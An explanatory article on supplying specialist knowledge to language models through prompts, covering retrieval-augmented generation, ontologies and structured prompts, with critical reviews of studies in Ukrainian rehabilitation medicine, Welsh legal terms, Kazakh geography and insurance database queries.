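# Can structured prompts and supplied context make a general-purpose language model reliable in specialised fields and low-resource languages?

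## How a language model is given knowledge through its prompt

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous body of writing. Given some text, called a prompt, it produces the words likely to follow, a small piece at a time. People use such models to answer questions, translate, summarise and write code. A general-purpose model does this for many subjects and languages, but it tends to do better where the training text was plentiful than in narrow professional fields and languages with little writing online. Anyone who needs it in one of those weaker areas can train it further, which takes data, money and access to the model, or write the missing knowledge into the prompt.

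A prompt is the text given to a language model. It holds the user's question and often much that the user never sees, such as instructions, worked examples and documents. Ordinary computer code usually assembles the prompt, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) calls this code the harness. The context is the material in the prompt that the model can draw on for its answer.

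### Training and reading

Models read and write in tokens: short words, parts of longer words and punctuation marks, all from a fixed list that the developers draw up before training. Training then sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how likely each token is to come next. *A Survey on Retrieval And Structuring Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) describes several stages: pre-training on large text collections, fine-tuning on instructions paired with responses, and reinforcement learning, which pushes the model towards answers that people prefer. Every stage changes the parameters, which then stay fixed. Whatever the model learned about potato diseases or Kenyan tax law is stored in them, but not as separate entries that someone could look up or correct. The model also has no information about events later than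 its training text.

A language model's parameters do not change when it reads a prompt. The model computes its answer from both the parameters and the prompt, so adding a sentence to the prompt can change the answer at once, and removing the sentence removes the effect. When the prompt contains examples of a task and the model follows their pattern, researchers call this in-context learning. Van Duijn's group sees the whole field giving more weight to this kind of learning, which happens while the model is being used, after years in which training got nearly all the attention.

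Supplying documents in the prompt is attractive to a hospital department or a ministry of agriculture, since neither is likely to train a model and both have documents. Jiang and colleagues also cite an evaluation in which this worked better than fine-tuning, both for facts the model already had and for new ones, though one evaluation does not settle the question for every field.

A model reads the text supplied in its prompt with the skills it gained in training, so a document in a language it barely handles may not help much. Bad context can also mislead it. *What Makes a Good Natural Language Prompt?* (Do, Dinh and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 150 papers and blog posts on prompting, cites experiments in which irrelevant passages distracted models and contradictions inside the prompt substantially lowered performance.

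### Retrieval-augmented generation

A medical library is usually too large to fit into a prompt. According to *ChunkRank* (2026), the context window, the most text a model can take in at once, ranges from 128,000 tokens for GPT-4 to 10 million for Llama 4 Scout, but the cost of an answer still rises with the length of the prompt. Models also tend to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt, a weakness researchers call "lost in the middle". Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) avoids long prompts by searching the documents first and supplying only the few passages that best match the question.

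In an invented example, a farm advisory service has 2,000 leaflets, and a farmer asks what to spray against late blight, a potato disease. Before the question arrives, the system splits the leaflets into passages, or chunks. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested passages of 80, 100, 120 and 140 tokens, and checked whether the correct answer had survived the splitting before running any search. Splitting sometimes leaves half the answer in one passage and half in the next, so some systems let neighbouring passages overlap.

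An embedding model, usually a much smaller neural network, then turns each passage into a list of numbers, its embedding. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The experiment above used 384 numbers per passage. When the farmer's question comes in, the same model embeds it, and the retriever, the component that ranks passages, compares the question with every passage. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

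cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's embedding, d is the passage's embedding, and n is the number of entries in each. |q| is the length of q, the square root of q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ², and |d| is the length of d, calculated the same way. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction. For example, the question's embedding might be (1, 2, 2), that of a passage on blight sprays (2, 1, 2), and that of a passage on storing seed (2, −2, 1). Each has length 3, so the spray passage scores (2 + 2 + 4) / 9, or about 0.89, and the storage passage scores (2 − 4 + 2) / 9, or 0. Many systems scale every embedding to length 1 in advance, so the top line of the formula gives the cosine directly.

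The retriever keeps the k passages with the highest scores. In *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), k was 5 in the main experiments. A passage with a high score is on a similar topic to the question but may not contain the answer. For example, a history of late blight in Ireland might score as well as the spraying advice. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) calls embedding similarity "a coarse proxy for relevance" and gives this as the reason for re-ranking the retrieved passages. One kind of re-ranker, the cross-encoder in *Generative AI-Based Virtual Assistant using Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), takes in the question and a passage together and outputs a score without making embeddings. It is slower than the retriever, so it scores only the passages that the retriever has already found. One setup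 in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) retrieves eight passages and keeps five after re-ranking.

In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), re-ranking the retrieved passages significantly raised the share of questions for which the right article appeared among the top passages, to nearly all of them. Re-ranking changed very little in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, but the re-ranker there scored passages by the cosine similarity of embeddings, much as the retriever had, so it added almost no new information.

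Keyword search is older and needs no embeddings. The standard method, BM25, scores a passage higher for containing the words of the question, especially the rarer ones. Jiang and colleagues describe keyword search as still competitive, particularly in specialised fields and where training data is scarce. It fails when the question and passage share no words, as when the farmer writes "late blight" and the leaflet uses only the organism's name, *Phytophthora infestans*. Embeddings can match the two if the embedding model was trained on enough relevant text. Many systems run both searches and combine the results.

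The system now builds the prompt. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* uses a simple template, with an instruction to answer from the context, then the five passages in document order, then the question. Order can matter, as early trials for *Continually self-improving AI* went significantly better with the passages before the question than after it. The model then writes its answer, but nothing in the procedure requires it to use the passages. It may rely on its training instead, or combine the two. If the retriever missed the right leaflet, the model may reply that it found nothing, or it may write a fluent answer from the wrong one.

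### Ontologies and structured prompts

Passages are prose, and the model has to work out from the prose how one fact bears on another. An ontology sets this out formally. It lists the kinds of thing in a field and the relations allowed between them. A tiny one for the advisory service could consist of three facts:

- A fungicide is a kind of treatment.
- A treatment controls a disease.
- A disease affects a crop.

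A knowledge graph stores facts as linked pairs, usually in a pattern set by an ontology. For example, it might record that mancozeb is a fungicide, that mancozeb controls late blight, and that late blight affects potatoes. Software can follow these links and list mancozeb as a treatment to consider for potatoes, even though no single entry mentions both. It can also reject "potatoes control mancozeb", because the ontology allows only treatments to control anything. Jiang and colleagues report that RAG over plain passages is weak on questions that need several linked facts, and they present such structures as a remedy. A developer can copy part of the graph into the prompt, use it to steer the search, or check the finished answer against it. OntoChatGPT, a system for questions about rehabilitation medicine in Ukrainian, builds its prompts around an ontology. Someone has to write and maintain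 the graph and ontology, and any wrong link copied into the prompt gives the model false information.

Structure can also go into the wording of the prompt itself. A structured prompt has labelled parts, for example:

```
TASK: Answer the farmer's question.
RULES: Use only the passages under DATA.
       If they do not contain the answer, write "not found".
DATA: [1] Mancozeb sprays protect potato leaves against late blight.
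      [2] Late blight spreads fastest in cool, wet weather.
QUESTION: What can I spray against late blight?
OUTPUT FORMAT: One sentence, then the number of the passage used.
```

The second rule gives the model an alternative to guessing. The output format lets a person or another program check whether passage 1 really mentions the product in the answer. It is less clear how much the labels themselves help. Do and colleagues sorted the advice in the literature into 21 properties of a good prompt, including clear objectives, examples and a coherent structure, and found that researchers had tested these very unevenly across models and tasks. In their experiments on reasoning, improving one property often helped more than improving several at once. The effects also differed between models, so a layout that works on one model may need to be tested again on another.

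### Low-resource languages

A tokeniser, the component that cuts text into tokens, works from a list of possible tokens. If the list holds few pieces of a language, that language's words break into many fragments. A leaflet in that language then fills more of the prompt and takes more computation to process, and a 100-token passage contains fewer words. To choose a tokeniser for a multilingual project, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, measured how many tokens each candidate needed per word in nine languages. They chose one with a list of about 250,000 tokens.

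The larger handicap is the amount of training text. Penedo and colleagues started from almost 100 snapshots of the public web. About 40% of the documents passed their test for English, and all other languages shared the rest. Some of that remaining text is mislabelled. For Swahili, their models did best after they discarded almost 65% of the text that the software had classed as Swahili.

Researchers call languages with little digital text low-resource, but they disagree on which languages qualify. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu, Tonja and colleagues, 2024) reviews 150 papers that use the term and finds definitions based on money and politics, speakers and devices, data and tools, and how much say a community has in what others build for it. *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) counts 1,073 languages that researchers have labelled low-resource, some with a few hundred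 speakers and some with over a billion.

It is better to rank languages on a scale of resources than to divide them into low-resource and high-resource. According to *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023), the most detailed scale at the time had six levels. Massoud and Ahmadi replaced the levels with a score from 0 to 100 for 8,168 languages, which combines a language's presence in text collections, models, tests and translated texts with the number of its grammars and dictionaries. Fewer than 1% of languages score above 75, and nearly 74% score below 10. Grammars and dictionaries count for so little that a language with nothing else scores at most about 17. The score measures whether resources exist, not how good they are, and it predicts performance on any one task poorly. For machine translation, presence in text collections alone tracked performance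 better than the combined score.

Arabic is among the top 20 in that index. For the five languages that matter most below, the sizes of their Wikipedia editions give a rougher but adequate comparison.

| Language | Wikipedia articles, December 2026 | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1,341,731 | High in its standard written form; some dialects have far less |
| Ukrainian | 1,445,920 | Fairly high, though English has 7.3 million articles |
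| Kinyarwanda (Rwanda) | 11,414 | Low |
| Tulu (south-western India) | 4,138 | Very low |
| Kalamang (western New Guinea) | No edition | Close to the bottom: a published grammar, almost no web text |

Article counts rank Wikipedia editions by size but show little else about them. The separate Egyptian Arabic edition has 1.6 million articles, more than the standard Arabic edition, but only 319 active users compared with 5,443.

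The less text a model has learned from in a language, the more the prompt has to supply. Models read Ukrainian and Arabic well enough that the prompt mostly needs to add specialist facts. For Kinyarwanda, the search for material to put in the prompt may also be unreliable, because embedding models have had little text to learn from too. For Kalamang, the prompt has to supply the vocabulary and grammar of the language.

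### Measuring a gain

Suppose a test set of 100 leaflets contains 20 about late blight, and a program has to pick them out. It picks 25, of which 15 are right and 10 are wrong. It misses five blight leaflets and correctly leaves out the other 70.

| Measure | What it gives | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that were right | (15 + 70) / 100 | 85% |
| Precision | Share of the picks that were right | 15 / 25 | 60% |
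| Recall | Share of the blight leaflets that it found | 15 / 20 | 75% |
| F1 | Precision and recall in one figure | 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) | 67% |

Accuracy overstates performance here because 80% of the leaflets are about something else. A program that picked none would be 80% accurate but have zero recall. F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall than a plain average is, so a system needs both to be good to get a good F1.

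Hit@k measures a search system by the share of questions for which a right passage appears among the first k results. For example, with one question for each of the 20 blight leaflets, if the right leaflet comes first for nine questions and in the top five for 16, Hit@1 is 45% and Hit@5 is 80%. A model given the top five passages would have to answer the other four questions from its training alone. *Continually self-improving AI* uses "recall" for what is in effect Hit@k.

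Suppose a language model answers 20 of 100 farming questions correctly from its training alone, and 60 when retrieved leaflets are added to its prompt. Few changes to a system triple its accuracy, but an adviser who passed on every answer would still give wrong advice 40% of the time. A rise from 96% to 98% is a much smaller gain, but it halves the errors. Reliability depends on the level of accuracy a system reaches and on whether its failures are visible. The farming service would be usable if the model replied "not found" to the other 40 questions, but not if it gave confident wrong answers, and a table of accuracy figures can show 60% in both cases.

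The 20% in this example is the no-context baseline, the score of the same model on the same questions without the supplied material. Without this baseline, the 60% would not be evidence that the leaflets helped. A newer model might get 58% right unaided, perhaps because the leaflets were on the public web and in its training text. Everything else in the comparison also has to stay the same. In *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, every method of splitting documents ran with the same model, template and settings, so that any difference in results came from the splitting. When a system combines retrieval, an ontology and a careful prompt, the baseline can show that the combination helps, but finding out which part helped takes an ablation, a rerun with one part removed.

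Comparing the two runs question by question is also useful. The rise from 20 to 60 could mean 40 new right answers and no losses, or 45 new ones and five previously right answers that became wrong because of a leaflet.

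## OntoChatGPT: questions about rehabilitation medicine in Ukrainian

Physical and rehabilitation medicine (PRM) is the medical specialty that helps people regain function after illness or injury. In *OntoChatGPT Information System*, published in June 2023, Palagin, Kaverinsky and two colleagues in Kyiv connected OpenAI's ChatGPT to an ontology and a set of structured prompts to answer PRM questions in Ukrainian from a professional handbook. They chose this approach to avoid the cost of fine-tuning.

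The paper claims that the method improves ChatGPT in a specialised field, helps in languages other than English, and would work with other chatbots. Its only scored test covers one chapter, one language and one chatbot.

### From a question to a JSON prompt

OntoChatGPT uses two ontologies. The context ontology connects passages of the handbook, called contexts, with the things they mention. The meta-ontology holds rules for writing prompts, which specify the fields a prompt for a given task needs, the wording that goes into each field, and the form the reply should take. The project's data repository, *Data for "OntoChatGPT Information System"* (Palagin, Kaverinskiy and colleagues, 2023), contains the three queries that fetch these rules for a particular task and language: one for the instructions, one for the input fields, and one for the structure of the reply.

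The prompts are in JSON, a text format in which every value has a named field. Palagin and colleagues write the instructions in English regardless of the user's language, because they regard English as ChatGPT's primary language.

One of their examples is the question "На що повинна спиратися ФРМ?", or "What should physical and rehabilitation medicine be based on?" (ФРМ is the Ukrainian abbreviation for PRM.) The software first tidies the text and then asks ChatGPT for the user's intents, meaning the kinds of information that the question may be after. Shortened, and with the question filled in, the prompt looks like this:

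```
{
  "information to provide": ["define intents", "find subjects", "find objects"],
  "text": "На що повинна спиратися ФРМ?",
  "language": "Ukrainian",
  "possible intents": ["subject", "cause", "way of doing", ...],
  "max intents number": 4,
  "output format": "JSON"
}
```

The full version lists 16 possible intents, asks ChatGPT for the probability of each one it finds, and includes a reply template so that software can read the answer.

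Another prompt asks ChatGPT for the question's named entities, the words and phrases that identify its topic. For this question it returned the noun ФРМ ("PRM") and the verb phrase "повинна спиратися" ("should be based"). The software looks these up in the context ontology and collects the contexts linked to them. This step replaces the retriever in RAG, but it matches entities instead of comparing embeddings, so a question whose entities are missing from the ontology gets no context. The whole chapter is about PRM, so the entity ФРМ probably did little to narrow the choice of contexts.

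A last prompt, which the software again builds by the rules in the meta-ontology, combines the chosen contexts with the intents and entities. ChatGPT replies with a result for each intent, or with "none" if the contexts hold nothing relevant. The question about PRM produced three results:

| Intent | Type | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Question | 0.8 | A description of PRM and the handbook, off the point |
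| Cause | Statement | 0.6 | The right answer |
| Way of doing | Question | 0.4 | The purposes of an international classification of disability, off the point |

The right answer came from the intent "cause", which ranked second and which ChatGPT had labelled a statement, although the sentence is a question. Software that kept only the top-ranked intent would have missed this answer. OntoChatGPT keeps all the results, so the user receives one right answer and two irrelevant ones. The probabilities do not help the user tell them apart, because ChatGPT generates these numbers on request, much as it generates words, and here it gave the highest one to an irrelevant answer.

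A knowledge engineer writes the meta-ontology by hand, drafting a JSON prompt, testing it in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for experimenting with the company's models, and editing the fields and wording until the reply is satisfactory. Palagin and colleagues call this process meta-learning, although it changes only the prompts.

### Thirty-four answers from one chapter

For the test, the team built the context ontology from the first chapter of the Ukrainian edition of the *White Book on Physical and Rehabilitation Medicine in Europe*. They sorted the system's answers into four groups:

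- 17 true positives, where ChatGPT gave a correct answer.
- 9 false positives, where it gave a wrong one.
- 7 true negatives, where it gave no answer and the contexts did lack the information.
- 1 false negative, where it gave no answer although the contexts contained it.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (17 + 7) / 34 | 70.6% |
| Precision | 17 / 26 | 65.4% |
| Recall | 17 / 18 | 94.4% |
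| F1 | 2 × 0.654 × 0.944 / (0.654 + 0.944) | 77.3% |

These agree with the published figures except for a small slip in precision (0.6534 for 0.6538), which also shifts the published F1 slightly.

The system rarely missed an answer that the chapter contained, but about a third of the answers it gave were wrong. Palagin and colleagues attribute the errors partly to ChatGPT's tendency to attempt an answer when the contexts contain too little information, and partly to intents that fit the question badly. They note that many wrong answers came with a right one, and suggest treating the wrong ones as supplementary information. That might suit a student browsing the subject, but someone who does not know the answer cannot tell which results are wrong.

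The way the team counted makes accuracy hard to interpret. They scored every answer separately, even when several answered the same question, so the 34 answers probably came from fewer questions. An irrelevant intent that returns "none" also counts as a success. If both irrelevant intents in the example above had returned "none", the question would have contributed three successes out of three, although the user would have received only one answer.

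With only 34 answers, luck also matters a great deal. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true accuracy that is reasonably compatible with a result. The Wilson method, which suits small samples, calculates it as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed accuracy (24/34), n is the number of answers (34), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This comes to (0.762 ± 0.163) / 1.113, or about 54% to 83%. For precision, 17 out of 26, the interval runs from about 46% to 81%. The method treats every answer as independent of the others, which answers to the same question are not, so even these wide ranges probably understate the uncertainty.

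Palagin and colleagues left out questions on unrelated subjects. The ontology would have supplied no context for these, so each would automatically have counted as a true negative and inflated the score. They also worded every question so that it would pass through all the stages of the system. Real users will sometimes use terms that the ontology lacks, and the test does not measure how often the search for contexts would then fail.

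The repository includes the test questions, ChatGPT's replies to each of the three prompts and the team's verdicts on the answers, so anyone can check the grading or put the same questions to ChatGPT without the ontology.

### 82% against 70%

Palagin and colleagues compare OntoChatGPT with the free version of ChatGPT. They report a response accuracy of 82% for OntoChatGPT and 70% for ChatGPT, and knowledge coverage of 90% and 80%. Both score 90% on semantic understanding. ChatGPT scores higher on conversational quality, with over 90% against 70%.

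The OntoChatGPT paper describes no protocol for any of these figures. It does not list the questions, give the number of answers, or explain how anyone measured semantic understanding as a percentage. It calls the figures a general representation and leaves an in-depth comparison for later.

The 82% also conflicts with their test, where accuracy was 71%. The closest number in the test is a modified F1 of 0.8276, which counts true negatives along with true positives in both precision (24/33) and recall (24/25). That is not an accuracy, and they do not say that the 82% came from it. If OntoChatGPT's accuracy was 71%, it was about the same as the 70% they give for ChatGPT alone. Even if the 82% and 70% are both correct, the difference may not mean much. If each system had given 34 answers, it would be 28 right answers against 24, which could easily be due to chance.

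A sound comparison would still need more than two systems. Palagin and colleagues note that the free ChatGPT had no deep knowledge of external documents, especially Ukrainian ones, so it presumably answered without the chapter. Any advantage for OntoChatGPT might then come just from having the text. Finding out what the ontology and the JSON add would require running the same questions through ChatGPT alone, ChatGPT with the same contexts as ordinary prose, and the full system. It would now also be worthwhile to give a current model the whole chapter with each question. The chapter takes up about ten journal pages in English, so the model could read all of it and the system would not need to choose contexts.

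### Ukrainian, and other chatbots

Changing the model can change the score by more than the 12 points in that comparison. *From Bytes to Borsch* (2024), a paper on fine-tuning models for Ukrainian, reports scores for unmodified commercial models on multiple-choice questions. In Ukrainian history, GPT-3.5 got 52% right, Google's Gemini 72% and GPT-4 83%. In language and literature, the same models got 27%, 41% and 47%. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 31 points in history with no ontology or special prompt. Palagin and colleagues describe ChatGPT as a product built on several GPT models but do not record which one produced their 34 answers.

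On open questions in the same study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored 97 for replying in Ukrainian, but GPT-3.5 scored 61 for facts and coherence and GPT-4 scored 79. So a model can reply in Ukrainian almost every time and still get many facts wrong.

The OntoChatGPT scores don't measure whether the Ukrainian itself is correct. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) tests models' grammar with 1,444 pairs of sentences on points such as the vocative case, agreement between numerals and nouns, and phrases copied from Russian. It compares the probabilities each model gives the two sentences, and also asks the model directly, with the sentences in both orders in case it favours a position. Two models with further training on Ukrainian had a much smaller deficit than the exact versions they started from. OntoChatGPT was meant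 to avoid that kind of training.

Palagin and colleagues tested only Ukrainian, a fairly easy case because ChatGPT already reads it well. The result therefore provides little evidence about languages that the model reads badly.

Palagin and colleagues state that the method is applicable to systems such as Google's Bard, which then ran on a model called PaLM 2, because the underlying principles carry over, but they did not test this. Any chatbot that accepts text can accept a JSON prompt. However, only repeating the 34-answer test on Bard could have shown whether it would find the same intents, return valid JSON and answer "none" at the right moments. The knowledge engineer had also edited the prompts until ChatGPT's replies were satisfactory, so they may suit ChatGPT better than other models.

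Kyrylo Malakhov, one of the four researchers, presented the system again in a chapter of a book by Ivanova, Kaverinskiy and colleagues (2024), *Modern Information Technologies in Scientific Research and Educational Activities*. The chapter repeats the 34 answers and the claim about Bard, with no new test of either, and omits the comparison of 82% with 70%.

### Welsh legal terms with and without a structured prompt

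A study of Welsh comes much closer to a fair test of structured prompts, because it used the same model with and without them. In *Assessing the Impact of CLEAR Prompt Engineering on LLM-based Term Extraction* (2026), Williams and Cooper asked ChatGPT-5 to pick out the legal terms in Welsh examination papers and marking schemes. The 21 files contained 67,962 words, or 179,727 tokens, which is about 2.6 tokens a word.

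CLEAR is a set of guidelines for writing prompts, and stands for Concise, Logical, Explicit, Adaptive and Reflective. The last two mean that the writer should study the output and revise the prompt. The structured prompt had 13 numbered steps, including instructions to ignore general vocabulary, turn plurals into singulars, review the list and delete doubtful entries. The unstructured prompt imitated a casual user asking for legal terms one per line "like in a shopping list". Williams and Cooper wrote both prompts in Welsh and in English and ran each of the four versions ten times, each time in a new session. They counted how many extracted terms appeared as legal terms in the *Termiadur Addysg*, a Welsh dictionary of educational terminology.

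| Prompt | Average number of terms | Share in the dictionary | Terms in the dictionary (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured, in Welsh | 175 | 60.7% | 106 |
| Structured, in Welsh | 141 | 68.7% | 97 |
| Unstructured, in English | 184 | 59.2% | 109 |
| Structured, in English | 107 | 71.1% | 76 |

The structured prompt raised the share of terms found in the dictionary by 8 percentage points in Welsh and 12 in English. Williams and Cooper used a paired significance test, although the unstructured and structured runs have no natural pairing. Both differences are also significant in an ordinary unpaired test on their averages and spreads. All ten runs used the same 21 files, so they show that the gain is repeatable on these texts but not that it extends to others.

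The last column of the table, which multiplies the two averages, shows that the model returned about 33 fewer terms that were in the dictionary when given the structured English prompt. It also returned about 44 fewer terms that were not in the dictionary. A terminologist who checks every candidate by hand would have much less to read, but would lose nearly a third of the good entries.

Williams and Cooper also found that the unstructured prompts led to more misspellings, more vague entries such as "adran 12" ("section 12"), and some terms that were not in the source texts. These problems mostly disappeared with the structured prompts.

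The experiment compares a carefully developed prompt with a deliberately poor one, so it does not isolate the effect of layout. Williams and Cooper gave the structured prompt more instructions and revised it after seeing early results, but did not revise the casual one. The added rule to turn plurals into singulars may have raised the score by itself, because dictionaries usually list nouns in the singular and a model that follows the rule will match more entries even if it understands the law no better. Scores for an intermediate version of the prompt might have helped to separate these effects, but Williams and Cooper do not report them. They also acknowledge that ChatGPT-5 may have been trained on both the examination papers and the dictionary, and that real legal terms missing from the dictionary counted against the model.

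Their results do not support the advice, which Palagin and colleagues follow, to write instructions in English. Scores for the Welsh and English prompts differed by 1.4 points without structure and 2.4 points with it, and neither difference was significant. Ten runs may be too few to detect a real gap of a few points. Legislation requires public bodies to provide services in Welsh, so Welsh law is unusually well documented, and ChatGPT-5 may know legal vocabulary better than the rest of the language.

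### Kazakh geography and a missing baseline

The Welsh prompts supplied no specialist knowledge beyond the texts. A system for Kazakh does include an ontology, and its test is far larger than OntoChatGPT's. In *Development of an Intelligent Information Retrieval System Based on Ontology*, Mukanova, Nazyrova and colleagues (2025) built an ontology of Kazakhstan's geography, with 17 regions, more than 90 cities, 414 rivers and 370 lakes, and assembled over 50,000 question-answer pairs.

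Kazakh builds long words by adding one suffix after another, so the system first breaks each word into its parts and works out the grammar of the question. It then matches the parts to entries in the ontology and writes a query in SPARQL, a language for searching this kind of data. For example, if a user asks what year the Abai district was formed, the system finds the stored date, 1928.

In the Kazakh system, the language model's main job is to supply material for the ontology before anyone asks a question, whereas in OntoChatGPT the ontology supplies material for the model's prompt. ChatGPT-5 reads web pages, such as the Wikipedia article on the geography of Kazakhstan, and lists places and the links between them. Software checks the new facts against the ontology's rules, and a person reviews them before the system adds them to its store. Mukanova and colleagues report that fewer than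 3% of these additions caused inconsistencies, which the automatic checks detected.

Mukanova and colleagues ran three versions five times each. They measured F1 and mean reciprocal rank, which is the average score across questions when each earns 1 point if the right answer comes first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on.

| Version | F1 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-QA | 0.62 | 0.45 |
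| With ontology | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| With ontology and large language model | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The ontology accounts for most of the gain. Adding the large language model in the last step raised F1 by 0.04, while each version's score varied by about 0.03 between runs. The full system did best on questions about who did something (0.81) and worst on questions about numbers (0.72).

None of the three versions is ChatGPT-5 on its own. BERT-QA uses BERT, a much smaller and older type of model that reads text but does not write replies as a chatbot does. The comparison can therefore show that the hybrid beats an older method, but even with more questions it could not show how ChatGPT-5 would do without the ontology. ChatGPT-5 might do well, since it probably learned much of this geography in training, or it might do badly in Kazakh.

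The test questions may also favour the ontology. Mukanova and colleagues used the same collection of question-answer pairs for training and testing, and do not explain how they divided it or where the pairs came from. If the questions came from facts already in the ontology, the versions with access to it had an advantage they would not have with users' own questions.

### Later work by the OntoChatGPT team

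Members of the Kyiv team continued to work on rehabilitation medicine, with less reliance on ChatGPT. *Natural Language-Driven Dialogue Systems for Support in Physical Medicine and Rehabilitation* (Kaverinsky and Malakhov, 2023) describes a system for health professionals and students, built around a rule-based dialogue mechanism. The system stores its earlier answers to save time and computing, and users can reach it through the messaging service Telegram. The repository for the resulting bot, *MedRehabBot*, lists English as the supported language and Ukrainian as in active development.

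Another project, described in *Development and Testing of a Large Language Models Prompt* (Kaverinskiy, Palagin and Litvin, 2024), tested how well ChatGPT writes Ukrainian from an ontology. The researchers reduced ten sentences from a text on computer architecture to pairs of words, each labelled with the relation between them. In a sentence about printers, for instance, one pair linked "copy" and "hard" as an object and its property. Using a JSON prompt that explained the labels, they asked ChatGPT to rebuild each sentence. They then measured the cosine similarity between the new sentences and the originals.

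The average similarity was high, at 0.87 with a multilingual embedding model and 0.81 with a Ukrainian one, but the two models showed almost no agreement on which sentences were good. One original sentence said that the hard disk, also known as a Winchester, goes into the system unit. ChatGPT's version, in the researchers' English translation, described a disk that "is hard, entering into the block, which is system". The multilingual model scored this at 0.88, slightly above its average, and the Ukrainian model scored it at 0.41. An average of 0.87 can therefore include sentences that no Ukrainian speaker would write.

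Kaverinskiy and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT conveys the general meaning but often writes unnatural sentences. They also concluded that a well-developed set of rules and templates can do considerably better. They left trials with other GPT models for future work, so this study does not test the claim about other chatbots either.

Kaverinskiy, Palagin and colleagues (2025), a larger group from the same circle, had language models answer questions about materials science by writing queries in Cypher, a language for searching graph databases. The models improved their queries by learning from corrected versions. The facts come from the database, and a person or program can inspect the query before trusting the result.

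## Insurance databases: using an ontology to write and check queries

An insurance company keeps its policies, claims and payments in a database, a set of tables linked by identification numbers. To find out which agent sold which policy, someone has to write a query, a short program that specifies what data to fetch and how to combine it. Most company databases use a query language called SQL, which many managers cannot write, so companies would like a language model to turn English questions into queries.

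OntoChatGPT used its ontology to select passages for the model to read. In the systems below, the model reads a description of the database and writes a query, which the database runs on its records. Figures such as premiums therefore come from the records rather than the model's memory, but the query may be wrong. A faulty query may stop with an error message, which does little harm, or run normally and return wrong figures.

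### One question in SQL and SPARQL

Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023), in *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, built a test around a standard data model for property and casualty insurance. One question asks for every policy with the agent who sold it, giving the policy number and the agent's ID. This SQL query would answer it:

```
SELECT p.Policy_Number, r.Party_Identifier
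FROM Policy p
JOIN Agreement_Party_Role r
  ON r.Agreement_Identifier = p.Policy_Identifier
WHERE r.Party_Role_Code = 'AG'
```

The test database treats a policy as a kind of agreement and an agent as a "party" with a role in it, and it has no table listing agents. The query has to join two tables through columns with different names and keep only the rows with the role code AG, for agent.

A knowledge graph of the same data uses the terms that people in the business use. In SPARQL, which the Kazakh geography system also used, the query is:

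```
SELECT ?policyNumber ?agentId
WHERE {
  ?policy :policyNumber ?policyNumber .
  ?policy :soldByAgent ?agent .
  ?agent :agentId ?agentId .
}
```

Names that begin with a question mark stand for unknowns, and each line between the braces describes a fact to look for. The middle line, for example, matches each policy to the agent who sold it, using the relation "soldByAgent" from the ontology.

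The company can keep its data in tables instead of moving it into a graph. It adds mappings that connect each term in the ontology to the right tables and columns, and software uses these to translate the SPARQL query into SQL. One mapping records that an agent is a party with the code AG, so whoever wrote it has already solved the hardest part of the question.

When the model writes SQL directly, its prompt lists the tables, their columns and the links between them, but the code AG appears only in the mappings. The model has to guess the code, and "Agent" would be as sensible a guess as "AG". Policy holders have the same kind of code, and 19 of the 43 test questions mention an agent or a policy holder. For many of those questions, even a human expert with only the prompt would have had to guess.

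### GPT-4 in 2023

Sequeda and colleagues used 13 of the full insurance model's 199 tables, with a few rows of invented data in each. They tested GPT-4 on each question with two prompts. One described the tables and asked for SQL, and the other contained the ontology and asked for SPARQL. The instructions were otherwise nearly identical, with no worked examples. Because GPT-4 can write a different query each time, they repeated the whole test many times between 20 September and 13 October 2023.

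A query counted as correct if it returned the same data as an expert's query, regardless of column order or headings. A missing column made it wrong. The questions fell into four groups, according to whether they needed a plain list or a calculation (such as a total, an average or a ratio) and how many tables they involved.

| Type of question | Number | SQL on raw tables | SPARQL with the ontology |
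|---|---|---|---|
| Lists, up to four tables | 12 | 25.5% | 71.1% |
| Calculations, up to four tables | 11 | 37.4% | 66.9% |
| Lists, five or more tables | 10 | 0% | 35.7% |
| Calculations, five or more tables | 10 | 0% | 38.7% |
| All | 43 | 16.7% | 54.2% |

(The paper also gives the 38.7% as 38.5%.)

The knowledge graph more than tripled overall accuracy, but 54% is still a poor score for a company that wants to act on the answers. Accuracy also varied widely between questions, so a manager asking a new one would not know how far to trust the answer. With SQL, GPT-4 failed on every attempt at 27 of the 43 questions. With the ontology, it failed every time on only five, and it answered 16 correctly in more than 90% of attempts.

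Some ordinary questions require very long SQL queries on the raw tables. The table of loss payments, for example, holds only identification numbers, and the amounts are in another table. A query about loss payments, loss reserves, expense payments and expense reserves therefore needs several joins before it reaches the policy or the agent. In the ontology, a claim has a loss payment, and the payment has an amount.

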